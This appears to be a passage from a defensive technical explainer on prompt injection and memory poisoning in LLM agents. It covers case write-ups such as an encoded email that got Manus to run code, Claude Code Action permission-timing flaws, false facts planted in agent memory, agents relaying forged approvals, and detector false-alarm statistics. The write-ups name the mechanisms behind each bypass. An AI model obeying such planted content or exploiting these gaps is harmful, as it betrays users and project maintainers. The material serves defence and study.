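Agents that can run code make the theorem's gap between filter and model a more practical concern, because they can decode text that a filter doesn't understand. Researchers at the security firm Salt Labs found an example in Manus, an AI agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes the case, which became public in October 2026.

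When the researchers sent an email with a hidden instruction in plain language, Manus identified it as malicious and told the user. They concluded that Manus had begun to follow the instruction before a security mechanism interrupted it. They then tried several encodings, and a rarely used one got through. Manus decoded the content by running it as code on the server, and warned the user only after the code had run.

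The code was a harmless test, and the company has since fixed the flaw. A filter could prevent this particular failure by decoding the content in isolation and checking the result before the agent uses it. But developers can't anticipate every encoding, and rejecting all unreadable text would also block some genuine error logs. A separate rule that stops the agent from running code taken from an email would work even if the filter couldn't decode the message. Salt Labs similarly called checks on prompts and model behaviour "necessary but not sufficient".

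### Why SQL injection has a cleaner repair

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection, the older attack on databases, without having to recognise hostile input. Suppose a website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's surname between two apostrophes. The name O'Brien contains an apostrophe, so the database treats "O" as the whole surname and "Brien" as part of the command. A filter could remove apostrophes, but it would damage the name and might miss other characters that can alter the command. A parameterised query avoids both problems by sending the name separately from the command, so the database doesn't run any part of the name as a command, even if an attacker wrote it.

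David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that language models have no equivalent fix. He particularly warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a suitable use for a language model.

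He fears that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection by adding language models to most of their software before they have designed for the risk. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases. Safer defaults made the flaw rare only after years of breaches.

### What filters can still do

Defenders can accept all of this and still use filters, because most security measures only make attacks harder. The critics' own data partly support this. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46. With GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard cut the search's success rate from 75% to 49%, although Prompt Guard made no difference.

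*SecPO* (2026), which trains the model instead of adding a filter, raised the mean cost of a successful attack on one model from $5.92 to $34.90. The higher cost might discourage someone who wants to attack thousands of small projects, but not someone who wants the publishing credentials of a popular one.

Filters are also useful against mass attacks, in which someone plants the same text in many places and never learns which copies failed. Of the 38,675 injections in *BrowseSafe++*, 96% are explicit rather than indirect or stealthy, and the detector blocked nearly all the originals in the test above. The real share of stealthy attacks may be higher, because the researchers collected pages that a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had already flagged. During 2026, they also found 133 combinations of method, position and goal that they hadn't seen before, so developers need to keep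 updating their filters.

A model used as a separate filter can catch attacks that it would follow while working on a task. Chen and colleagues had 15 models classify pages and, in a separate run, carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the classification run.

A filter's refusals can also warn of an attack while it is still being developed. David C points out that failed tool calls may give this warning, because attackers usually have to refine their text. If the maintenance project blocks an account after five flagged reports, a search that needs 46 attempts becomes much harder to run.

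Attackers can avoid some of these warnings by practising elsewhere. Anyone can download Prompt Guard and test messages against a private copy. Kurakin and colleagues found that practice on an older model carries over to a newer one. When one copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked another, the defender resisted in 91% of scenarios if the attacker started without prepared methods, but in 73% if it had a library of methods developed on an older Gemini. The private copy won't match the target exactly, since the attacker may not know the user's request or which other checks are running, but practising on it can reduce the number of attempts needed against the target.

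### Combining two filters

Suppose the project uses two filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks, and refuses any report that either one flags. If their errors are independent, both miss

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

or 1% of attacks. If they always miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing and both miss 10%. For errors with correlation $\rho$, the joint rate is

$$0.01 + 0.09\rho$$

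| Relation between the errors | $\rho$ | Attacks missed by both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10 |
| Partly shared | 0.5 | 55 |
| Identical | 1 | 100 |

Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably share many errors. Results from Chen and colleagues give a sense of the overlap within a single model, GPT-OSS 20B, which checked each page as HTML, as simplified text and as a list of page elements. The best single view caught 73.7% of attacks, and at least one of the three caught 87.7%, leaving 12.3% undetected. If the errors had been independent, the paper's figures imply that only about 2.6% would have escaped. Combining the views also combines their false alarms. One view alone flagged 35% of harmless pages, so a rule that acts on any alarm would refuse at least that many.

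Even if two filters fail independently, an attacker can keep trying new wordings. If each wording had a separate 10% chance of passing a single filter, an attacker would have a better-than-even chance of getting one through after seven attempts. Adding an independent filter with the same pass rate would lower the chance per wording to 1% and raise the number of attempts to 69. That helps, but an attacker could still make that many attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal would need fewer, and a wording that passes both filters may also work on other projects that use the same pair. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded against combined filters, though they give no separate success rate for the combinations.

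*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) therefore recommends combining detectors that work in different ways, so that a change that fools one is less likely to fool another. It also points to signals that an attacker can't easily alter, such as where the text came from. However the stranger rewords the bug report, a provenance label kept by the software will still mark it as coming from outside the project.

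## Is one check on arrival enough?

Developers can write and test a single ingress check in one place, and it can wrongly refuse each item only once. But it protects the agent only if the agent later uses the same content, for the same purpose, and still knows who wrote it. People who want repeated checks point out that a user can edit an issue after approval, that an email can return weeks later as a remembered fact, and that one agent can pass on a stranger's text under its own name. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* supports repeated checks for memory, warning that checking only at the public entrance leaves three other routes into memory unchecked: tool results, messages from other agents, and the summaries an agent makes of its own records.

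### Edits after approval

Programmers call the gap between checking something and using it a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Agents on GitHub are prone to it because their software often checks the event and fetches the text later, perhaps after the job has waited in a queue.

An outsider could exploit this gap with the token that RyotaK extracted from the sorting agent. The outsider could wait until someone with write access mentioned Claude in a new issue, then edit the issue before Claude fetched it. Claude would then read the outsider's text as a request from the person who had passed the permission check. The workflow that answers such mentions could obtain a token with write access to the code, so an outsider could start by opening an issue and eventually change the software.

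Anthropic's fix ignores later edits, so it can lose a genuine request if a maintainer corrects a typo a few seconds too late. It also requires the software to have the exact time of the approved event.

### The event-identity flaw

Claude Code Action sometimes got that time wrong. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw that the security firm CodeAnt reported to Anthropic on 5 August 2026. It affected workflows that start when someone adds a particular label to an issue. The action checked whether that person had write access, then left out any comment written or edited after the label. But it took the label's time from the newest event in the issue's history that added a label of that name, no matter who had added it.

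GitHub's triage role lets a collaborator comment and manage labels but not change the code. CodeAnt's test followed this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:59 | The issue already contains the maintainer's task |
| 10:01 | The maintainer adds the label, and the action approves the run |
| 10:02 | A triage collaborator posts a comment |
| 10:03 | The collaborator removes the label and adds it again |

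The cutoff should have been 10:01, which would have excluded the comment. But while the approved run was still preparing its prompt, the software found the collaborator's 10:03 event and used its time as the cutoff, which let the comment in. The permission check had correctly approved the maintainer and refused the collaborator's own attempt to start a run, whereas in the "[bot]" bypass it admitted the wrong sender.

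The maintainer asked the agent to copy the latest release-approval value from the discussion into a file, then commit and push it. The collaborator's comment contained only a value, so a filter that looks for instructions would have found none, and an agent that used the value was doing what the maintainer had asked. In three consecutive runs, the action pushed the collaborator's value. It left the value out when nobody had added the label again, when the later label had a different name, and when the code required both events to come from the same person.

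CodeAnt ran the test on a local copy of a project, with a local test fixture in place of Anthropic's servers. The test therefore shows that the value reached the prompt and that the action's tools would push it, but not how often a live model would comply. An attacker also needs a triage role, a workflow of this kind and a short window of time. Anthropic confirmed the flaw and rated it 7.5 out of 10. On 24 August, Jha knew of no confirmed fix.

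### Tying permission to one event and one copy

In both cases, the software gave permission for one thing and used another. To prevent this, a permission should name an exact event and a fixed copy of the content. If $e_0$ is the approved event, $c_0$ the content at that moment and $H$ a hash function, the agent may use content $c$ for event $e$ only if

$$\mathrm{id}(e) = \mathrm{id}(e_0) \quad \text{and} \quad H(c) = H(c_0)$$

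In the maintenance example, the receiver would save the webhook's identifier and the text of the bug report when the maintainer approves the run, then give the agent the saved text. If the agent had to fetch the report again, the software would compare the hashes of the saved and fetched text and stop if they differed.

Sometimes the software has to reconstruct the event from the project's history. Jha recommends that it then accept only an event by the same person, ignore anything that happened after the webhook arrived, and refuse to run if more than one event fits. Matching the person isn't enough, because the same maintainer might remove the label and add it again, which would admit whatever strangers had written in between.

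A fixed copy also has drawbacks. The agent misses genuine corrections, and a web page the report links to can still change. The copy also preserves any harmful step already in the report when the maintainer approved it.

### Content that returns as memory

Text can also become dangerous without changing. Many agents have a long-term memory where software saves summaries, extracted facts or whole messages. When the user makes a later request, the software looks for memories with a similar meaning and adds them to the prompt. Similarity doesn't show whether a memory can be trusted, so an outsider's email that the agent once summarised can come back as an apparent fact about the user's colleagues. *PerMIT* (2026) therefore keeps the provenance label on a summary, so that summarising untrusted text doesn't make it trusted.

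In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) measured what happens without such protection. In one attack, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the agent finds the claim in its memory and uses the attacker's address. The researchers tested 16 attacks on five memory systems and four models, repeating each test five times. The systems stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and the agents acted on it about 60% of the time.

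Filters that checked inputs on arrival did badly because they looked for instructions, and a false address isn't one. DataFilter detected none of the attacks. PromptArmor, using GPT-5.4-mini, detected 85% of those worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) also found that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning, and that agents which save and retrieve more freely are easier to exploit.

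A planted memory doesn't always affect what an agent does later. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), an attack planted its memory in 24 of 25 cases in both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Separate tests measured the whole attack on agents' actions. It succeeded 3% to 66% of the time, depending on the test, when the later request was close to the attacker's goal, and at most 5% of the time when it was not.

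### A-MAC, an admission rule for memory

A developer can add an admission rule at the point where the agent saves a memory. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, proposed one in March 2026 called A-MAC. It gives each candidate memory $m$ five scores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

$$S(m) = w_1 U + w_2 C + w_3 N + w_4 R + w_5 T$$

The weights add up to one, and A-MAC saves the memory if $S(m)$ reaches a threshold. Training on labelled conversations set the weights and a threshold of 0.55. The last column of the table gives invented scores for the email with the false address, assuming the agent already has the real one.

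| Signal | How A-MAC measures it | False address |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, $U$ | A language model rates how useful the item is likely to be later | 0.9 |
| Confidence, $C$ | Overlap in wording with the conversation | 1.0 |
| Novelty, $N$ | Difference from the most similar stored memory | 0.1 |
| Recency, $R$ | $e^{-0.01\tau}$ after $\tau$ hours, which halves about every 69 hours | 1.0 |
| Type, $T$ | Rules that favour lasting information over passing states | 0.8 |

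With equal weights, the false address scores 0.76 and A-MAC admits it. The trained weights would give a different total, but none of the five signals depends on who wrote the item. The confidence score is meant to catch facts the model made up, but it can't catch a lie in an email, because A-MAC checks the memory against a record that includes the email. When a new memory conflicts with an old one, A-MAC keeps the version with the higher score, so the false address might replace the real one.

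Zhang and colleagues tested A-MAC for usefulness but not against attackers. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, it saved 97.2% of the memories worth keeping, but only 41.7% of what it saved was worth keeping. That gives an F1 score of 0.583, compared with 0.541 for the best competing system. Much of that score comes from admitting nearly everything. When they varied the threshold on other data, A-MAC's F1 score was 0.571 at a threshold of 0.55 and still 0.529 at 0.30, where it kept every useful memory.

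Torres and colleagues later tested A-MAC against their planted messages. It saved 84% of them on average and never less than 54%.

### Checking at storage and again at retrieval

Torres and colleagues also built a defence, AM-Sentry, that does consider the source. In its middle setting, a language model scores each candidate, and ordinary code computes

$$\text{usefulness} = 0.6\,u + 0.4\,r, \qquad \text{vulnerability} = t\,(1 - o)$$

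where $u$ is the expected use, $r$ the reliability, $t$ the type of content and $o$ how well the system can identify the origin. It saves the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability below 0.6. An instruction ($t = 1$) in an untrusted email ($o = 0.2$) has a vulnerability of 0.8, so the code refuses it. Contact details have $t = 0.1$ and a vulnerability of only 0.08. If the model rates them as essential ($u = 1$), the false address gets in even with a reliability of zero. This may help explain why the setting still saved 70% to 84% of the attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

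The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that looks for signs of manipulation in the first. It stored 15% of the attacks on average with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest.

A second check examines each memory when the agent retrieves it. It removes memories that are irrelevant to the request, contain orders from untrusted sources, contradict trusted information or make outside claims that nobody can verify. With both checks, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on average, or 20% with Llama.

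These averages don't show that the second check adds much to the strictest setting. If agents save 15% of attacks and act on 60% of those, as they did without a defence, the success rate would be 9% even without a second check. For Llama, the same calculation gives 46%, so the second check probably helped there, although Llama's agents were less likely than average to act on planted memories. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence or adapt to it.

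### Choosing memories and wording them

Even a true memory may not belong in every answer. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) gives the example of a user who has owned bitcoin since 2013. That fact helps an assistant explain how to buy bitcoin, is little help in working out what the user should invest in now, and is irrelevant to the user's CV. An agent that checks a memory only when storing it can't tell which answers the memory belongs in, because it doesn't yet know the questions.

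In October 2026, Liu and Ding tested two ways of selecting memories after retrieval. One judges each memory as a whole, while the other first splits it into parts, such as a preference and a factual claim. The table shows how often the model failed with each method, on 300 questions per row.

| Failure | All memories inserted | Whole memories selected | Parts selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preference distorts a factual answer | 45.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
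| A preference affects an unrelated answer | 33.3% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
| A memory overrides contrary evidence | 91.7% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| The model ignores a preference it should use | 14.7% | 22.3% | 20.0% |

Across all four kinds of question, failures fell by 6.7 points when whole memories were selected and by 8.8 points when parts of memories were selected. The selection methods also add instructions about how to use each memory, so selection alone may not explain all of the improvement. In a separate test that changed only which memories the model received, irrelevant use of memories fell from 42.5% to 25.0%.

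Liu and Ding also gave the model the same selected memories under two sets of headings. The failure rates differed by only 0.8 points, well within what chance could produce. They tested only two wordings, but neither solved the problem of memories that contradict the evidence. As long as such a memory stayed in the prompt, it misled the model at least 82% of the time. Giving the model no memories prevented these errors entirely but also removed nearly all personalisation.

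The last row shows the downside of selection. Before the test, the researchers set a target of at least ten points fewer failures, with no more than three points of accuracy lost on any task. Selecting parts missed both thresholds, and accuracy on personalised questions fell by six points. These tests didn't involve attackers.

### When one agent speaks for another

An agent can also receive a stranger's text in a message from an agent it trusts. The maintenance project's sorting agent might read a bug report claiming that the maintainers have approved the attached patch, and repeat the claim to the coding agent. The message does come from the sorting agent, so it passes a signature check. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that authenticating the channel isn't enough, because the attacker doesn't need access to it.

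Models may also trust other agents too much. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a malicious request when another agent made it. Across 1,488 chains of interaction in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), risk rose with the level of trust between agents. In *MemPoison* (2026), false content in memory corrupted answers more often when it came from other agents and tools than when it came from users.

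*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tested a relay of this kind, with four agents working in sequence as supervisor, researcher, validator and executor. One of the attacks placed a forged approval in a document that the system retrieved. With an authorization check after the validator, the attack misled the validator 100% of the time but caused no unsafe actions, because the check stopped them.

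In the maintenance example, ordinary code should look up the approval in GitHub's own records before the coding agent applies the patch. The sorting agent's message should also keep the provenance label showing that the claim came from the stranger. If three agents repeat the claim, the project still has only one source for it. *PerMIT* likewise does not count repetition as independent endorsement.

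### Delay and lost information

Comparing hashes, event identifiers or labels takes very little time, so software can repeat these checks at every step. Repeating a language model's judgement takes longer. A-MAC takes about 2.6 seconds per candidate memory, and a single call to a language model accounts for 98% of that time. Some systems save long-term memories in the background, where the user doesn't notice the delay, but a check at retrieval can make the user wait for an answer.

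*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how many tokens such checks add, and how much they block, when nobody is attacking. A language model that checked each message before storage increased token use by 1.5% and blocked 0.4% of the messages. The same model, checking memories at retrieval, increased token use by 3.0% and dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged. Using both checks with two simple rules increased token use by 4.5%.

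Each question retrieved ten memories. If the drops had been independent, the chance that a question lost at least one would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.022)^{10} \approx 20\%$$

The measured share was 14.9%, because the check often dropped several memories for one question and none for most others. An outside reviewer judged 48 of 50 sampled drops unjustified, with Bhowmik settling the unclear cases. Of those 48, 26 removed something relevant to the question, and in three of those 26 cases the agent answered correctly without the check but wrongly with it. Overall accuracy didn't measurably fall, but the study covered only five conversations and one model, and could have missed a loss of a few points.

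The check at retrieval received only a short extract, without the question or the original message. It also evaluated a memory every time the agent retrieved it, so one mistake could recur. Bhowmik suggests giving it both the question and the original message, but hasn't tested this.

Lowering the rank of untrusted memories loses information too. If an attacker can word a memory so that its similarity to the user's request rises by 0.2, the system must penalize untrusted memories by more than 0.2 to keep trusted ones ahead. But the similarity scores of honest memories may differ by no more than that, so a customer's accurate but untrusted report would rank below almost any trusted memory, however loosely related. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) found that a penalty large enough to resist such an attacker excludes untrusted content altogether.

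An email agent could therefore keep the message about a colleague's new address, record where it came from, and check that origin again when the user asks to write to the colleague. If the address came from an outsider, the agent can ask the user to confirm it before sending anything.

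## What do wrong refusals and wrong acceptances cost?

Asking a user to confirm an address takes a few seconds, while sending a contract to an attacker may do a company great harm. The strictness of an admission rule should depend on the size of both losses and on how likely the input is to be hostile.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that an input is hostile, $R$ the cost of a false refusal and $A$ the cost of a false acceptance, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the input then has an expected cost of $pA$, and refusing it has an expected cost of $(1-p)R$. Refusal is cheaper when

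$$pA > (1-p)R, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{R}{R+A}$$

Suppose a hijacked agent would cost the maintenance project $10,000, while losing an ordinary bug report costs $5, because someone else will probably report the same bug. The project should refuse a report if $p$ exceeds 5/10,005, or about 0.05%. For the email about a security hole, if missing a real warning would cost $50,000, the threshold rises to 50,000/60,000, or about 83%. The project should then accept an email with a 50% chance of being hostile, if the only choices are to accept or refuse it.

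The project can also hold the email for a person to read. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived the rule for this choice in papers of 1957 and 1970. In its simplest form, every error costs the same and abstaining costs a fraction $d$ of an error. A classifier should then abstain whenever its most probable answer has a probability below $1-d$. With unequal costs, and a reviewer who costs $h$ and is always right, the project should hold an input when

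$$\frac{h}{A} < p < 1 - \frac{h}{R}$$

At $20 per review, the bug report doesn't meet this condition at any value of $p$, because reviewing it costs more than losing it. The security email meets the condition for any $p$ between 0.2% and 99.96%.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose the project receives 100,000 items a year, of which 10 are hostile. Its filter catches 95% of the hostile items and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

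| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |
| Total | 1,009.4 | 98,990.6 | 100,000 |

The filter flags about 1,009 items, of which about 9.5 are hostile, so a flagged item has a 0.94% chance of being hostile. For at least half the flagged items to be hostile, the filter would have to flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless items.

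The filter can still be worth using. A report it refuses has a 0.94% chance of being an attack, well above the 0.05% threshold for refusing an ordinary bug report. Without the filter, the ten attacks would cost $100,000. With it, the project loses about $5,000 to missed attacks and $5,000 to lost reports, so it saves about $90,000.

That result depends on how much harm an admitted attack does. If the model obeys only one hostile text in a hundred, the average cost of admitting one falls to $100 and the threshold rises to 4.8%. The project would then do better to ignore the filter's alarms, losing $1,000 a year instead of the roughly $5,050 it would lose by refusing every flagged item. Limiting what the agent can do also reduces the harm from an admitted attack, which raises the threshold.

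The project could try to avoid some false alarms by raising the filter's threshold. *PromptShield* (2025) tested Meta's first Prompt Guard at several settings. At the default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard caught 22.82% of attacks and flagged 2.91% of harmless texts. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 reduced false alarms to 1.03%, but detection fell to 12.81%. Because about one harmless text in a hundred still scored above 0.99988, an engineer can't use a detector's score as $p$ without first checking on labelled traffic how often items with that score are hostile.

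Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, hides the problem. In the example, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) found a similar imbalance in LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant. Only 0.814% of submissions in the first phase and 0.337% in the second achieved the attacker's full goal. A program that always predicted that the attack would fail would be right more than 99% of the time.

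### How common are planted instructions?

Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* describes a Google study that it dates to 23 April 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. It used software to find familiar attack phrases, its Gemini model to assess whether each passage belonged in the page around it, and people to check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many of these were in articles about prompt injection.

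The remaining passages included pranks, attempts to promote a business and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A few were attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly by crude methods. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of cases or the share of pages affected, so its study gives no value for $p$.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases, then reviewed the matches.

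| Item counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Web addresses searched | 1.2 billion |
| Phrase matches | 27,860 |
| Matches confirmed as instructions to an AI system | 12,075 |
| Pages with a confirmed instruction | 9,676 |
| Hosts with a confirmed instruction | 285 of 24.8 million |

That is about one page in 124,000. At that rate, the filter in the example would raise about 1,300 alarms for each real one.

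The chance that a page will harm a visiting agent's user is probably lower. Site operators wrote 80.6% of the confirmed instructions, often to stop AI systems from using their content. More than half of these were in HTTP headers, which an agent that reads only the page's text would never see. Only 220 of the confirmed instructions were in comments and other posts by users. When Khodayari and colleagues showed such pages to 13 models, the models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time when given plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page's structure was preserved.

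A phrase search misses attacks with unfamiliar wording, and attackers choose their targets. The person who attacked Cline wrote an issue for that project, so a web-wide average would have been a poor guide to Cline's risk. To estimate its own risk, a project needs to label a sample of its incoming items.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Some harmless items are more likely than others to trigger an alarm. A developer who asks whether it is safe to ignore a compiler warning uses the word "ignore", which appears in many attacks. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject from 339 harmless sentences of this sort. They found words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, then had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. The table also shows how many attacks each detector caught in other collections.

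| Detector | Attacks caught | NotInject sentences correctly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 97.1% | 0.9% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 48.6% | 56.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 87.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 86.7% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 87.3% |

Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack but also flagged nearly every harmless sentence. Li and Liu gave an early version of their own detector, InjecGuard, each item in its vocabulary separately to find which words it mistook for attacks. They then retrained it with 1,000 harmless sentences containing those words, which raised the share of NotInject sentences it allowed from 64.3% to 87.3% without reducing its detection of attacks. But in tests by Nasr and colleagues, protecting an agent with the detector, now called PIGuard, roughly halved the number of harmless AgentDojo tasks the agent completed.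 Doing well on NotInject therefore doesn't guarantee few false alarms elsewhere.

Newer safety models do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.54% of those with three. IBM's Granite flagged 1.77% and 10.62%, respectively.

*PIDS-Bench* is a harder test. It includes 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts or similar subjects, taken from public collections, and another 600 harmless prompts that its researchers wrote to resemble attacks. The best detector they trained had an F1 score of 98.8% on ordinary test data and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in that data, but it flagged 31.4% of the prompts from public collections and 48.1% of those written to resemble attacks.

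Three designs were trained five times each, and no threshold kept the F1 score at 95% or above while flagging at most 10% of the public security prompts. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the written prompts but left many on the public ones. Vocabulary seems to be part of the cause, because a simple list of attack phrases flagged 22.9% of the harmless lookalikes but caught only 3.5% of attacks.

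Detectors' error rates also depend on document length and format. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long documents. On academic papers, three flagged every harmless document, and two others flagged nothing, including the attacks. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 75% of harmless papers, 41% of résumés and 95% of emails, compared with 15.2% of the lookalikes in *PIDS-Bench*.

These errors are expensive for the maintenance project because genuine security warnings look like attacks. Suppose 20 of its 100,000 items are such warnings, each worth $50,000. If the filter refuses 1% of them, the expected loss is $10,000. If it refuses 31.4%, the loss is $314,000, more than the $90,000 the filter saves. *PIDS-Bench* uses deliberately difficult prompts, so the real rate may be lower, but under these assumptions the filter loses more money than it saves once it refuses more than 9% of the warnings.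 A person could review all 1,009 flagged items for about $20,000, which is worthwhile if the project can't separate the warnings from ordinary reports beforehand.

### Which harmless events should start the agent?

A notice that a build has succeeded can be genuine and harmless and still not justify running a model. If $q$ is the probability that an event deserves a response, $C$ the cost of a pointless run and $M$ the cost of missing a useful one, the software should start the agent when

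$$q > \frac{C}{C+M}$$

Estimating $q$ with a language model can cost more than the runs it prevents. One desktop assistant described in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* checks every 15 seconds whether to offer help, which means 240 model calls an hour. The paper proposes a small trigger model that works in three steps:

1. Software turns the user's session into a graph. Each event is a node, linked to the events before and after it and to the files, programs, searches and web pages it involved. If the user edits one script three times, all three events link to the same file.
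2. A fixed text encoder converts the nodes' text to numbers. A small network then passes information along the links three times, so that each event's numbers reflect what happened around it.
3. The network estimates whether the latest event deserves help and scores the items linked to it. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the software starts the language model and gives it the session's history and up to 20 of those items.

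Training adjusts only 1.16 million parameters, and the whole trigger takes up about 220 megabytes. The researchers compared it with language models on ProactiveAgent, a benchmark of desktop activity. About 24% of the test events called for a suggestion, while silence was acceptable for 51%. The AUC here measures how well each trigger ranked the events that called for help above the others.

| Trigger | AUC | Time per event, server | Time per event, laptop |
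|---|---|---|---|
| Graph model | 0.738 | 11 ms | 14 ms |
| Qwen3-0.6B, answering yes or no | 0.668 | 40 ms | 162 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, answering yes or no | 0.644 | 79 ms | 1,157 ms |
| Qwen3-0.6B, writing a suggestion first | 0.505 | 3,927 ms | 11,966 ms |

The graph model is fast, but in about a quarter of comparisons it ranks an event that needs no help above one that does. The full system improved the F1 score of all 14 language models tested, by 16.7 points on average. Choosing when to act accounted for only a small part of that gain. Running the language model on every event, with the same selected items and prompt, lowered the average score by 3.2 points, while replacing the selected items with random ones lowered it by 8.6 points. A scoring model rated the suggestions, so the results don't show how users would feel about the interruptions.

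If the trigger's scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 would suit a user who minds a pointless interruption as much as a missed opportunity. But the scores were off by 0.33 on average, so a developer should choose the threshold by testing.

The trigger also doesn't check for attacks, and a hostile email worded to seem urgent may look highly relevant. For the maintenance agent, a simple rule may be enough, such as starting on the first failed build of the main version and ignoring successful builds.

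### Floods, duplicates and loops

Even if each bug report is worth a run, 10,000 in one night may not be. At an assumed 50 cents per run, they would cost $5,000. A common rate limit gives the agent $r$ permits an hour and lets it save up at most $b$. Each run uses one permit, so the number of runs in $t$ hours can't exceed

$$b + rt$$

With $b = 10$ and $r = 20$, at most 170 runs can start in eight hours, at a cost of $85. But if everyone shares one limit, a flood of junk also uses up the permits that genuine reports need. The project can set a separate limit for each sender, but an attacker may open many accounts, so the project should also reserve some permits for maintainers and the build server.

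Removing duplicates also saves runs. A webhook's sender may deliver an event again if it gets no timely reply, and the list of identifiers that blocks replays will catch the second copy. But when forty builds fail for the same reason, each has its own identifier, so the software has to compare something else, such as the name of the failed test. A loose comparison can merge two crashes with different causes. If the software attaches the later reports to the first one instead of deleting them, a maintainer can separate them again.

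A queue can handle short bursts but not a lasting overload. If 30 events arrive each hour and the agent can handle 20, the queue grows by 10 an hour. After eight hours, it holds 80 events, and a new one waits four hours. The project then has to decide what to discard. An old build status is useless once a newer one arrives, but an old bug report may still be the only record of a flaw.

Claude Code groups events that arrive while the agent is busy, so Anthropic suggests separate sessions for independent streams to let Claude work on them at the same time. Separate sessions would also keep a stranger's message out of the context where the model reads a trusted alert.

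An agent can also flood itself by accepting events that it caused. If each run posts two comments and each comment starts another run, the tenth round after the first will contain $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ runs. Ignoring events from the agent's own account stops this loop, but it doesn't stop a loop between two agents that answer each other. Stopping that requires a limit on the number of runs that one original event can cause.

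### Silent drops, logs and review

Wrong acceptances often cause visible damage, such as a leaked token. When a filter wrongly drops a message without notifying the owner, the owner never sees the message and may conclude that the filter makes no mistakes.

Claude Code channels can also give the sender a false confirmation. The code that passes an event to Claude Code can confirm only that it wrote the message to the connection. Anthropic's sample webhook receiver then replies "ok" to the build server that sent the event. If an organisation's policy blocks the channel, Claude Code drops the event, but the build server still records a successful delivery, so nothing prompts it to retry. Developers who need confirmation have to track each event themselves and give Claude a tool for reporting back.

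GitHub's integrity filter logs each item it removes, including the author, the author's association with the project, the tool call that fetched the item and the reason for the removal. Maintainers can limit a log download to runs in which the filter removed something. If a regular contributor keeps appearing in those logs, maintainers can add that person to the trusted list.

This works on GitHub because the removed issue is still on the project's page. A refused email needs a quarantine, a store that keeps the whole message until a person releases or deletes it. The agent shouldn't have access to the quarantine, or it might read the refused text while searching for something else.

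AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* recommends setting the strictness of each check by the likelihood and impact of the risk, then adjusting it using false-positive rates. Human review can supply those rates. In the example, about 99 of every 100 flagged items are harmless, so even a small sample would reveal false refusals. Missed attacks would be much harder to find this way, because the almost 99,000 items accepted each year contain only half an attack on average. To measure misses, the project would have to send test attacks through the filter.

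The project also has to decide what to tell a sender whose message it refuses. A detailed explanation would help an attacker refine the next attempt, while silence would leave a security researcher waiting for an answer. The project could return a specific error to senders it has verified, such as the build server, and send everyone else the same neutral receipt whether or not the filter flagged their message. The receipt could include another way to reach a maintainer.
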